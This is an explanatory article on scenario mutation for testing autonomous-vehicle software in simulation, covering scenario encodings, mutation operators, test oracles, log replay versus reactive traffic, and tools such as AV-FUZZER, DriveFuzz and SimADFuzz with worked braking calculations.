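# Scenario mutation in autonomous vehicle testing: adding road users, changing their motion, and judging the failures that result

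## What is a driving scenario, and what does it mean to mutate one?

Scenario mutation is a way of testing autonomous vehicles in simulation. A tester takes a driving scene, changes it according to a defined rule, runs the vehicle's software in the changed scene, and checks whether the software fails. The change can be as small as slowing a car in the next lane by one metre per second.

Testers work this way because the situations that matter most are rare. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a system would need more than 11 billion miles of road driving to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Recorded driving doesn't supply enough of these situations either, since most of it is uneventful. For example, cars seldom cut in at a short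 gap in recorded data, even though planners have to cope with it (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*). Testers also can't list every case, because there are too many; *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) calls the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite".

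But recordings contain many harmless overtakes, merges and crossings, and a harmless overtake may be only a few metres from a dangerous one. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings like these into photorealistic near-accidents.

### The parts of a scenario

*Road vehicles* (2022), a vocabulary for this field published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a scenario as a "sequence of scenes", usually including the automated vehicle and its interactions as it carries out the driving task. A scene is a snapshot of everything present at one moment and how those things relate to one another. In the standard's example, a pedestrian starts to cross the street while the vehicle under test approaches at a preset speed. The vehicle should slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

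The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the system under test controls, according to ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, part of the OpenSCENARIO standard for describing scenarios. A neighbour is any other road user whose presence or motion the tester can change. Papers often call this an NPC, short for "non-player character", a term from video games.

To run in a simulator, a scenario needs a map, a starting state for each road user, and some account of how the neighbours move over time. Zeng and colleagues give each road user i a state at every time step,

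s_i(t) = (x, y, v, θ),

which holds its position, speed and heading. The scenario is then the set of these states for all road users over all steps. Other encodings are coarser. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, describe each neighbour by two lists: its speed in each second, and its manoeuvre in each second (go straight, change to the left lane, change to the right lane). Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, use a format with five fields: map, mission, actors, puddles and weather. The encoding limits what a mutation can reach. No edit to Chen and colleagues' lists will produce rain, or a driver who drifts slowly over a lane marking.

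Scenarios also differ in how exact they are, and Zhong and colleagues distinguish three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words ("the ego car drives on a straight road at high speed"). A logical scenario gives ranges for values such as speed (10 to 20 m/s), and a concrete scenario gives exact values (15 m/s). A simulator can run only a concrete scenario. The logical scenario sets the range within which a tester may change each value.

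A seed scenario, or seed, is the unmodified scene from which mutations start. It may be recorded, generated by a model trained on recordings, or drawn at random. Researchers disagree on whether a scenario should include the ego vehicle's motion. Zeng and colleagues include it because their method also generates a suitable response for the ego vehicle. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) leaves it out and defines a scenario as the neighbouring road users' manoeuvres in a given environment. The driving software then determines the ego vehicle's path during the run, so a tester can run two versions of the software in the same scenario and compare their behaviour.

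### Mutation as a function

A mutation operator is a function. It takes a scenario S and some parameters p, and returns another scenario:

S′ = m(S, p).

The result, S′, is a mutant. A mutant is itself a scenario, so the tester can apply another operator to it, and a chain of small changes can produce a scenario very different from the seed.

One of Chen and colleagues' operators, Long Deceleration, shows how little an operator may do. It lowers a neighbour's speed by 1 m/s in every second from the start of the scenario up to a chosen time t, and never below zero:

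v′(τ) = max(0, v(τ) − 1) for τ ≤ t.

In the seed, the neighbour was safely through before the ego vehicle arrived. If t is 8 seconds and the neighbour never comes near a standstill, it ends up 8 metres behind where it was in the seed. That is roughly two car lengths, which can be enough to create a conflict, meaning that two road users reach the same place within a short time of each other.

An operator may also involve randomness. The operator in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) turns a seed s into a mutated s′ by altering randomly chosen neighbours, usually favouring those with the most influence on the ego vehicle. Other operators insert a car or, as in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), swap a neighbour's vehicle model for another of the same type.

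### One pass through the test loop

In an invented example, three cars are on a two-lane highway. The ego vehicle drives in the right lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A following car stays 25 metres behind it at the same speed. A passing car overtakes on the left at 28 m/s and moves into the right lane 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. In the seed, the passing car holds its speed and draws away, and nobody has to brake.

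The tester picks the operator "brake this car at a m/s² for d seconds" and applies it to the passing car from the end of its lane change, with a = 4 and d = 3. The car now slows from 28 to 16 m/s. If the ego vehicle simply held its speed, the gap after τ seconds of this braking would be

12 + 3τ − 2τ² metres.

Only 3 metres would remain after three seconds, and the cars would touch a third of a second later.

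The simulator then runs the mutant with the real driving software in control of the ego vehicle. In a conventional system such as Baidu's Apollo, a perception module detects objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, the planner decides the ego vehicle's path and speed, and a control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Suppose the ego vehicle starts to brake after one second, also at 4 m/s², until it matches the speed of the car ahead. The gap settles at about 11 metres.

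The oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run counts as a failure. Here the rule is "any collision involving the ego vehicle", and so far the ego vehicle has passed. The tester records the result and tries a = 6. Suppose the software takes two seconds to respond this time. By then the gap is down to 6 metres and closing at 9 m/s, and the ego vehicle hits the passing car even if it brakes as hard as before. This run counts as a failure, and the tester stores the scenario, the parameters and the motion of every car so that an engineer can run it again.

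Real test loops follow the same steps. Chen and colleagues run each scenario on Apollo until the ego vehicle collides or time runs out, log the position and speed of every road user throughout, and save the collisions that the ego vehicle caused. In Li and colleagues' AV-FUZZER experiments, a simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so ten hours allowed fewer than 170 consecutive runs. With so few runs, a tester has to choose mutations carefully.

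Collision is the most common oracle, but there are many others. Cao and colleagues use four outcomes: collision, running a red light, invading another lane, and getting stuck. Other oracles check whether the vehicle leaves the road or breaks another traffic rule. The choice of oracle strongly affects the failure rate, which is the share of runs in a stated set of scenarios that the oracle marks as failures. For example, an ego vehicle that stops at the first sign of trouble and never moves again may well pass a collision oracle, but it fails an oracle that checks for getting stuck.

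An oracle's verdict also does not identify the cause of a failure. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, the original failure was a collision with a road user in the ego vehicle's path. A language model given only the label "collision" proposed a variant that ended with the ego vehicle running a red light. Even two runs with the same label can come from quite different interactions.

### Closed loop and log replay

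In a closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. If it brakes, it is further back at the next step, and its sensors receive a different view. In an open-loop test, the recording plays unchanged whatever the planner outputs, and the tester compares that output with what the human driver did. The highway example only works in closed loop, because it depends on how the ego vehicle responds to the braking car.

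Under log replay, the neighbours repeat their recorded motion and do not react to the ego vehicle. A closed-loop simulation can still use log replay, and many do. *RealEngine* (2025) offers this combination under the name "non-reactive simulation". Other simulations use reactive neighbours instead. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the nuPlan benchmark, moves its reactive cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. It leaves pedestrians and cyclists unreactive, on the grounds that their behaviour is hard to model.

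Log replay can cause unrealistic collisions because replayed cars don't react to changes in the scenario. In the recording, the driver of the following car had no reason to slow down. In the first mutant, the ego vehicle correctly brakes to 16 m/s, but the following car continues at 25 m/s and hits it from behind about five seconds after the passing car began to brake. An oracle that checks only for collisions counts this as a failure, although any attentive driver in the following car would have braked.

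Experiments suggest that this happens often. In an early comparison, *SimNet* (2021) tested one learned planner in both kinds of simulation and counted 60 rear collisions under log replay and 2 with reactive neighbours. Some of the 60 happened only because the ego vehicle drove slightly slower than the recorded car had. Log replay can also miss faults. Side collisions rose from 4 under log replay to 9 with reactive neighbours, and the reactive simulation revealed more cases of overly passive driving.

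More recent planners show the same pattern. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Under log replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision. The researchers blamed the ego vehicle for a collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle ran into it from behind. By that rule, it had blameless collisions in 195 of 656 episodes under log replay, but in only 9 of the same 656 when the neighbours could react. Collisions that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a difference within the range of chance. Only 6% of the blameless collisions followed braking above 4 m/s², so falling somewhat behind the recorded car's position is apparently enough to cause one. The researchers have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real drivers, so the 9 may be too low, but the details of one traffic model are unlikely to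 explain a drop this large.

Mutation alone does not remove the problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the neighbours keep to their listed speeds and manoeuvres for the whole run, whatever the ego vehicle does. Like recorded neighbours, these scripted ones do not react to the ego vehicle, so a tester who uses either kind needs a way to sort the resulting collisions by fault.

### Where the idea comes from

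The basic idea is older than self-driving cars. In the late 1980s, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin who was working over a phone line during a storm noticed that stray characters from line noise were crashing ordinary programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* with a program called fuzz, which fed random characters to 88 standard utilities on several versions of UNIX. Roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities on each version crashed or hung. The oracle was equally simple. A program failed if it crashed or looped forever, and nobody checked whether its output was right.

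Later fuzzers often start from a valid input and alter it, because most programs immediately reject purely random input. Driving scenes call for the same approach. Cars placed at random may overlap or end up in a field, whereas a small change to a working scene usually produces another working scene.

Evolutionary search gave testers a way to guide the changes. In 2004, Wegener and Bühler's *Evaluation of Different Fitness Functions for the Evolutionary Testing* treated the design of tests for an automatic parking system as an optimisation problem. They scored each generated scenario by how well the system parked, and used the search to find scenarios where it parked badly. The search found failures faster when the score was based on area rather than distance.

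AV-FUZZER, by Li and colleagues, combined the two approaches for traffic. It used a genetic algorithm to evolve the manoeuvres of neighbouring vehicles, then fuzzed around the near misses. In 20 hours of simulation it found 13 safety violations in Apollo 3.5, a version now long out of date, while random fuzzing found one. AV-FUZZER has since become a baseline for newer methods. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison on straight roads, it found 6 types of collision, while their own method found up to 12. DriveFuzz, from 2022, added oracles based on real traffic rules and found 30 new bugs in two other driving systems, Autoware and the CARLA simulator's Behavior Agent.

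### A different thing with a similar name

Scenario mutation is easily confused with mutation testing, a long-established software engineering technique for evaluating a program's tests. In mutation testing, an engineer alters a copy of the program, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a minus, and calls the altered copy a mutant. The tests then run on both the original and the mutant. If any test gives a different result on the mutant, the mutant has been "killed". A mutant that survives points to a kind of fault that the tests would miss, unless the alteration makes no difference to how the program behaves. Scenario mutation instead alters the driving scene to test the unaltered program.

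*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes mutation testing for self-driving software, with faults injected into the messages that pass between its modules. A mutant might delete one detected obstacle from the perception module's output between the second and third seconds of a run, so that the planner briefly works as if the road were clear. A scenario "weakly kills" this mutant if the fault changes the steering or throttle but leaves the outcome as safe as before, and "strongly kills" it if the fault makes the vehicle break a safety rule that the unaltered software kept. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments, but it suggests a use for scenario mutation. When a mutant survives every existing test, a search could vary the weather and the motion of nearby road users to look for a scene in which the fault does harm.

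## What kinds of mutation are there, and what makes an operator well designed?

The limits that encodings place on mutations explain much of why different tools find different failures in the same driving software. In the highway example, the passing car finishes its lane change at 28 m/s and then brakes at 4 m/s² for three seconds. Some encodings can express that edit exactly, and others can't express it at all.

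### What each encoding can express

Chen and colleagues list a vehicle's speed for each second, so a tester can easily make the vehicle brake by writing 28, 24, 20 and 16 m/s into consecutive slots. But one-second intervals are too coarse to represent a driver who brakes hard for half a second.

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes each neighbour's trajectory as a series of positions, each with a speed. The braking becomes two points, one where the lane change ends, at 28 m/s, and one 66 metres further on, at 16 m/s. A tester can move either point any distance in any direction, including sideways. The trajectory doesn't specify times, so moving one point also changes when the car reaches all the later ones. The same file sets the types of road users, the time of day, the weather and static obstacles, which can go anywhere on the map, even on a crosswalk.

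*Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) splits each OpenSCENARIO file into a fixed template and a set of blocks for the weather, the signals, the obstacles, each neighbour, and each event in a neighbour's sequence of actions. The braking is one event block, with a target speed of 16 m/s and a linear transition lasting three seconds. The tester can replace that block without changing the others.

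Route files control motion only indirectly. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) converts recorded scenes into files for SUMO, a traffic simulator. A route file lists each vehicle's driver type and the road segments it will follow, and SUMO's car-following and lane-changing models compute the motion. A tester therefore cannot make the passing car brake at a given moment. The nearest available edit is to swap its driver type for one of six presets (aggressive, cautious, emergency, eco, balanced or speeder), and the car then brakes only if the surrounding traffic requires it.

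Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) call the road users in *SCENORITA* "fully mutable". Nine values describe each one: an identifier, start, destination, length, width, height, speed, type, and whether it moves. Earlier tools fixed many of these values. By their account, AV-FUZZER always used two neighbours that set off from the same places. In SCENORITA, a path-finding algorithm picks the route and standard controllers handle steering and speed, so none of the nine values sets when a car brakes. SCENORITA can put a slow lorry on any suitable lane of a 107-kilometre map of Sunnyvale, but it can't express the highway example.

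### Five things an operator can change

The table groups operators by what they change in the scene and gives one definition for each class. The steering operator comes from Foresee, the tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. Foresee takes a run without failures, predicts where the ego vehicle came close to a failure, and cuts out the 6 or 10 seconds around that moment. It then mutates the nearest neighbour at the start of the clip.

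| What changes | Operator | Parameters and range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is present | Add a road user, or remove a random one | Probability 0.1 for each; 10 to 30 road users per scene | Huai and colleagues |
| Motion along the lane | Replace a target speed of x m/s | x to 1.5x to speed up; 0.5x to x to slow down | Ji and colleagues |
| Motion sideways | Set the nearest neighbour's steering | Random value from −1 to 1, the simulator's full range | Foresee |
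| What road users are | Replace a vehicle's dimensions | Length 4 to 14.5 m, width 1.5 to 2.5 m, height 1.5 to 4.7 m | Huai and colleagues |
| Surroundings | Change the weather and, with it, the road's friction coefficient | 0.2 to 0.5 in rain; 0.5 to 0.8 in fog | Ji and colleagues |

The friction range affects braking more than its numbers suggest. A car's maximum deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s², so from 25 m/s the ego vehicle needs at least 64 metres to stop at a coefficient of 0.5, and 159 metres at 0.2. In the highway example it braked at 4 m/s², which is impossible once the coefficient falls below about 0.41.

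Some operators belong to more than one class. Foresee's vehicle-model swap changes the neighbour's type and often its speed, and can even turn a bicycle into a pedestrian. One of PlannerForge's edits fits no class in the table because it moves the ego vehicle's destination without changing the traffic.

Random noise on a starting position also affects more than one class. Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, has a "mutate" statement for this purpose. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, it adds Gaussian noise to an object's position and heading:

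x′ = x + kσz,

where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, σ is the property's standard deviation, and k is a scale factor that the tester can set. Scenic's *Syntax Guide* gives default standard deviations of 1 along each horizontal axis and 5° for heading. The factor k is 0 until the tester writes "mutate", which sets it to 1 unless the tester gives another value.

When positions are in metres, those defaults are large for highway traffic, though they may be fine for a test of parked cars. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so sideways noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre puts it over a lane marking about 40% of the time.

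### Keeping the mutant physically valid

A mutant is physically valid if real vehicles could carry out the motion in it. A mutant in which a car jumps three metres sideways between two time steps is useless as a test, no matter how badly the ego vehicle responds.

Gao and colleagues measured how much the encoding matters by comparing PlannerForge with an earlier tool, From Words to Collisions, on the same 200 scenarios. Both use a language model to write the edits, but PlannerForge's model edits route files, while the earlier tool's model writes raw coordinates. Only 31% of the earlier tool's edits were physically valid, compared with 98% of PlannerForge's changes of driver type, 98% of its changes of route and 95% of its edits that added or removed vehicles. PlannerForge's edits also produced more valid new collisions, from 31 to 58 depending on the type of edit, against 16 for the earlier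 tool.

People define the operator, SUMO supplies the physics, and the language model picks an edit and fills in the file. When the prompt only asked for a change of driver type, the models got none of the edits right, because it didn't include the parameter values behind each preset. Once the prompt included those values, the best model got essentially all of the edits right. In runs of the full pipeline, 12 to 17% of the route changes and of the additions and removals still failed at the modification stage, as scenarios passed through SUMO and back.

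Re-simulating the traffic is one way to keep mutants valid, but an edit to one driver can then also change the motion of the cars behind. Other tools repair or discard bad values. Sun and colleagues add Gaussian noise and clip the result to the valid range. Clipping concentrates mutants at the limit. For example, if a tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 m/s to a speed of 28 m/s and caps the result at 30 m/s, nearly a third of the mutants will drive at exactly 30 m/s.

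Huai and colleagues face a harder version of the problem because they also create new road users by exchanging values between two existing ones. A pedestrian walking at 10 km/h may inherit a car's speed of 50 km/h. Their tool replaces any such value with a random one from the permitted range, which keeps the scene valid but loses whatever made the parents worth combining. Sun and colleagues avoid part of this problem by never exchanging positions between scenarios. Foresee discards any replacement vehicle that is too long for the gap between its neighbours. This check is reasonable, but it means the tool will rarely place a lorry in dense traffic.

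### Making the change small enough to explain the failure

If a seed passes and its mutant fails, the fewer differences there are between the two, the easier it is for the tester to find out why.

Ji and colleagues build this into the way they assemble scenarios. They add blocks in a fixed order (weather, neighbours, signals, events, obstacles), and each scenario differs from its parent by one added block. If a parent passes and its child fails, the added block is the first suspect. The price is a fast-growing tree. With two versions of each of n blocks, it holds

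2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

scenarios, which is 62 for five blocks and 2,046 for ten. From 33 seeds, which a language model reconstructed from Californian accident reports, they generated 4,373 scenarios and kept 1,832 after removing near-duplicates. They ran these on Autoware.ai, the first generation of the open-source Autoware system, and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Most were rough driving, and 179 were collisions.

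Comparisons within the tree suggested some plausible triggers. Scenarios with two neighbours accounted for 62.5% of the collisions, although they were only about half as common as scenarios with one. The researchers also blame bad weather because 73.7% of the collisions happened in rain or fog, but this evidence is much weaker. If clear, rainy and foggy scenes were equally common, two thirds of the collisions would happen in rain or fog even if weather had no effect.

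When a parent scenario passes and its child fails, the added block may have caused the failure only in combination with the blocks before it, so the tester should remove those one at a time and run the scenario again. The difference could also be chance, because simulators don't always give the same result twice. The Foresee researchers ran every experiment three times for this reason.

Foresee keeps its changes small in a different sense, by limiting them to one neighbour and a few seconds. Short clips are easier to explain, but they leave less time for a change to have consequences. With four mutated versions of each clip, Foresee found about 94 collisions at 274 risky moments for InterFuser, a learned driving system, when the clips lasted 10 seconds, and 73 when they lasted 6 seconds. For a second system, Transfuser, the count fell from 28 to 8.

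A single edit can change several things at once. In one of Foresee's examples, a slow nearby vehicle crosses the ego vehicle's path too late to endanger it. The tool replaces that vehicle with a different model, which is also faster, and it collides with the ego vehicle. The new shape may have played no part in the collision. A tester could check by keeping the original model and changing only its speed.

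SCENORITA evolves scenes with 10 to 30 road users over many generations, so there may be no passing scene similar enough to compare with a failing one. An engineer then has to work out the cause of the failure from the logs.

### Units, bounds and combinations

A parameter without a unit is hard to judge. Foresee's steering values run from −1 to 1, and the researchers argue that the mutants are realistic by design because the simulator accepts that range. But suppose that 1 means front wheels turned by 35°, on a car with 2.8 metres between its axles. At speed v and wheel angle δ, following the curve takes a sideways acceleration of about

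v² tan δ / 2.8.

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), lateral acceleration reaches 8 m/s² at a steering angle of about 13°, which is close to the limit of grip on a dry road. If the tool draws steering values evenly, nearly two thirds of them would make the car skid at that speed. The simulator can compute a skid, so the mutant is physically valid, but it isn't the "small, targeted" change that the researchers set out to make.

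Relative bounds have a similar weakness. Ji and colleagues' speed operator can change a car's speed from their default of 6 m/s to between 3 and 9 m/s, which is ordinary town driving. The same operator could raise the speed of the passing car on the highway to 42 m/s (151 km/h). They also list maximum acceleration in m/s, a unit of speed. They limit sideways offsets to half the road's length, though they presumably mean its width, so anyone repeating the work would have to check the code for both settings.

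Operators should also work well in combination. Some pairs cancel out. For example, speeding a car up by a quarter and then slowing it by a fifth restores the seed, so simulating the result shows nothing new. Other pairs depend on order. In SCENORITA, if one mutation sets a car's speed to 50 km/h and the next turns the car into a pedestrian, the pedestrian must get a new speed and the first edit is lost. Ji and colleagues apply their operators in a fixed order, which prevents some of these problems because a neighbour is always in place before its events.

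Two edits that are each valid alone can produce an invalid scenario together. Suppose one operator lowers the friction coefficient to 0.3 and another scripts the passing car to brake at 6 m/s². On that road no car can brake harder than about 2.9 m/s². If the simulator moves scripted neighbours without regard to friction, the passing car stops as though the road were dry while the ego vehicle slides into it. Changing a traffic light can cause a similar problem, since a scripted neighbour that crossed on green will now run a red light. Ji and colleagues rightly tie friction to the weather, but braking limits should also depend on friction.

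### Plausible bounds can hide rare dangers

Tight bounds keep scenes believable, but they also exclude the odd behaviour that a tester may most want to see. Huai and colleagues chose theirs carefully, using government statistics and regulations. They limit pedestrians to speeds of 4.5 to 10.5 km/h, which they describe as average walking and running speeds. Averages make poor limits, because many people walk more slowly than 4.5 km/h and someone sprinting for a bus easily exceeds 10.5. All vehicles must also follow the direction of traffic, so the tool can never produce a wrong-way driver.

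One of their findings shows how a tighter bound could make the tool miss a failure. A car was driving straight ahead in its lane at only 12 km/h. Apollo 7.0, the version they tested, predicted that the car would leave the road, kept going at 30 km/h and hit it from behind. The tool allows vehicles to go as slowly as 8 km/h. With a minimum of 15 km/h, which would sound reasonable for city traffic, this scene could not have occurred.

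Loose rules also cause problems, because they can produce many collisions that aren't the ego vehicle's fault. Huai and colleagues ran AV-FUZZER on Apollo 7.0, using a version that other developers had partly rebuilt. In one 12-hour experiment, 190 of its 570 scenarios ended in a collision. A neighbour hit the ego vehicle from behind in 69 of these and changed lanes recklessly in the other 121. The researchers counted none of them as faults in Apollo. Their own tool found 62 distinct collisions in twenty 12-hour runs, leaving out any in which something hit the ego vehicle from behind or the neighbour was on a lane boundary. That rule probably excludes some real faults, but an engineer would still learn more from the 62 collisions than from the 190.

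It makes sense to treat physical and behavioural limits differently. A car cannot brake harder than its tyres allow, so an operator can enforce that limit strictly. Wrong-way drivers and sprinting pedestrians do exist, so an operator can allow them and record how far each value lies outside the normal range. The tester can then analyse those runs separately.

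## How is an extra road user added to a scene?

An operator that adds a car to a scene has to supply the car's type, position and route, plus a rule for how it behaves once the simulation starts. The first three can stay unchanged when an operator only slows a recorded car. A poor choice for any of the four can make the mutant useless as a test.

### The steps of an insertion

The tester first chooses which type of road user to add. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, drew from eleven pedestrian models, five vehicles, a deer and a turkey. They tested Apollo 7.0, a version from December 2021, on simulated camera and laser-scanner data, so the software had to detect each added road user before it could plan around it. In one run, Apollo turned left and hit a deer that its perception module never detected.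 When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo avoided the collision. Many testers would have missed this failure because they give the planner perfect object data.

The new road user then needs a position. Pham and colleagues choose a random point within the ego vehicle's detection range, since a car half a kilometre away would rarely matter. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, similarly keep new road users within a set distance of the ego vehicle's starting point. The road user next needs a speed and a route. Often only the destination is chosen, and a path-finding algorithm connects it to the start. The last step is to choose how the road user behaves, such as whether it brakes for other traffic.

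Before running the scene, the tester checks that it makes sense. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, require four things of every vehicle:

- It starts on the road, at a permitted speed.
- It is far enough from other vehicles in its lane to avoid an immediate collision.
- Its goal is some distance away, so that it has to drive.
- It can reach that goal without breaking a traffic rule.

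These checks take little time compared with simulation. When a new road user overlaps a building or another road user, Kim and colleagues' tool, DriveFuzz, draws another position at random. It needed 300 retries on average and up to 2,000, yet simulation took 94% of the total time.

DriveFuzz also loads every road user before the ego vehicle sets off, so that none suddenly appears in front of it. This is harder to arrange in a recorded scene, because the ego vehicle may already be moving when the scene starts, and a car added just ahead of it has in effect appeared suddenly.

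### A car 12 metres ahead

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a car appears 12 metres ahead in the same lane and holds a constant speed. The required deceleration is the constant braking the ego vehicle would need in order to avoid contact. It has to lose the speed difference Δv before it uses up the gap g, which takes

a = Δv² / 2g.

The table applies this formula to three speeds for the added car. The last column assumes the ego vehicle takes half a second to start braking, during which the gap shrinks by Δv/2 metres.

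| Speed of the added car | Speed difference | Required deceleration, braking at once | Required deceleration, braking after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 4.2 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² |
| 0 m/s | 15 m/s | 9.4 m/s² | 25 m/s² |

On a dry road, tyres usually allow braking at about 8 m/s². The same operator with the same gap can therefore produce an easy, hard or impossible test, depending only on the added car's speed. The hard test is also very sensitive to delay. If the ego vehicle takes one second to respond to the car at 5 m/s, only 2 metres remain and it would have to brake at 25 m/s².

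A tester can turn the formula round to find the smallest gap worth using. With a response time t and a braking limit b, it is

g = tΔv + Δv² / 2b.

For half a second and 8 m/s², this gives minimum gaps of 4.1 metres for the fastest of the three cars, 11.3 metres for the middle one and 21.6 metres for the stationary one. The operator could choose a speed first and then draw a gap above the limit. The limit only accounts for braking. If the lane beside it is free, an ego vehicle might steer around a stopped car that it could not stop behind, so a full test of avoidability has to consider steering too.

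The ego vehicle's starting speed matters as much. DoppelTest, an earlier tool that Cavaleri and colleagues use for comparison, starts every vehicle from rest, so a parked car 12 metres ahead is easy to avoid.

### Lawful drivers, reckless drivers and parked cars

DriveFuzz gives each road user it adds one of four behaviours. An "autopilot" actor obeys the traffic rules and uses the simulator's data to avoid other traffic. A "maneuver" actor follows a timed list of actions, such as driving forward and then changing to the left lane. A "linear" actor heads straight for its destination and ignores everything in between, and an "immobile" actor does not move. Later mutations can change an actor's position, destination, speed and trajectory, but not its type or behaviour.

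Two constraints are meant to rule out scenes in which the autonomous vehicle has no chance of avoiding a collision. The spatial constraint keeps road users a few metres apart at the start and clear of buildings. The temporal constraint caps speeds conservatively, for example at 20 mph (about 9 m/s) for vehicles and 6 mph for pedestrians. Together with the four behaviours, these constraints prevent a pedestrian from waiting at the kerb and leaping out at the last moment.

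The speed cap offers only limited protection against collisions. When the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, even the fastest permitted car ahead of it is 6 m/s slower, and slower cars are harder to avoid. Nothing prevents a linear actor from driving into the ego vehicle's side, either.

DriveFuzz combines these behaviours into four mutation strategies. The adversarial strategy adds maneuver actors that cut in near the ego vehicle. The congestion strategy adds only autopilot actors, which crowd the road but drive lawfully. The entropy strategy adds linear and immobile actors, and the instability strategy adds slippery puddles instead of road users. In each cycle, the tool adds one actor or puddle, tries several variations, and builds the next cycle on the variation in which the ego vehicle drove worst.

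DriveFuzz found 30 bugs, 17 in Autoware and 13 in CARLA's Behavior Agent, in versions that are now at least four years old. Kim and colleagues judged that an attacker could trigger 11 of them by placing or moving a nearby object. The other 19 depend on the location, the route or the road surface. For example, Autoware lost track of its position under bridges, and Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green. Many of these bugs would probably have appeared on an empty road too, and rerunning the scene without the added road user would show which ones.

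Some of the 11 clearly needed another road user. Behavior Agent checked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it hit vehicles in the lane it was turning or moving into. Autoware clipped a stationary car that partly blocked a junction, because its perception and planning modules both treated the ego vehicle as a point with no width. This happened only when the parked car stood within a particular 66-centimetre stretch of road. A tester who placed the car at random along 50 metres would put it in that stretch about once in 76 runs, which would take over three hours at DriveFuzz's average of 150 seconds per run.

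Four of the 11 are weaker evidence of a fault. In these, a reckless vehicle approached from the side or from behind, and the ego vehicle did not try to get away. Kim and colleagues count this as a missing feature in both systems, while Huai and colleagues' rule would exclude the hits from behind. Evasive action would be useful, but lacking it is less clearly a fault than turning into traffic the car should have checked for.

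### Replacing neighbours that play no part

A car with a random start and destination may never come near the ego vehicle. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) therefore checks how each neighbouring vehicle moved in the previous run. It removes a vehicle as "stuck" if the vehicle travelled less than 10 metres in total, or as "leaving" if it got no closer to the ego vehicle over any 10-second window. It replaces each removed vehicle with a new one on a random route, so the scene always has two neighbouring vehicles and five pedestrians.

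To test the replacement rule, the researchers compared the full tool with a version that mutated vehicles at random but selected scenarios in the same way. In three hours of testing InterFuser, the full tool brought 15 neighbouring vehicles within 50 metres of the ego vehicle and caused 3 collisions, compared with 8 vehicles and 1 collision for the random version. The collision counts are too small to mean much, but the increase in nearby vehicles is what the rule was meant to achieve.

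The full tool found 28 unique violations in those three hours, compared with 10 for a version that also selected scenarios at random. In ten-hour tests it found 111 in InterFuser and 55 in LMDrive, which uses a language model to drive. That total of 166 compares with 16 for AV-FUZZER, 81 for DriveFuzz and 93 for TM-Fuzzer, another tool that manages the traffic around the ego vehicle. Yang and colleagues treat two violations as distinct if they happen more than 10 seconds or 30 metres apart, so one underlying fault can count many times.

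Only 41 of the 166 were collisions, and the rest were lane invasions or cases of the ego vehicle getting stuck. Some of the LMDrive collisions were with roadside barriers, after the software misread the lane markings and steered too little. An added car may have played no part in these barrier collisions.

The replacement rule can also discard useful neighbours. The parked car that exposed Autoware's missing width would count as stuck. In the highway example, if the scene begins when the passing car finishes its lane change, that car moves away throughout and would count as leaving, even though it causes a collision if it brakes hard enough. A tester could try one braking mutation on such cars before removing them.

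SimADFuzz also changes the routes of the ego vehicle and the remaining vehicles in the same step, so the new car may not be the cause of a failure in the mutated scenario.

### Adding a car that should make no difference

The insertions so far are meant to obstruct the ego vehicle. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a scene in which the ego vehicle takes the best path, and adds vehicles and traffic cones that leave that path open. If the ego vehicle then takes a worse path, the changed decision counts as a failure, even without a collision.

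Their tool builds the newcomer's route one step at a time:

1. Work out everywhere the newcomer could get to in the next two seconds, given its limits on speed and steering.
2. Remove the area that the ego vehicle covers in those two seconds on its original path, and the areas that other road users cover.
3. Pick a random point from what is left and continue from there. If nothing is left, abandon the insertion.

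The researchers checked the mutants by replaying the ego vehicle's original path in each one. The vehicle could still complete the trip in 97.9% of them.

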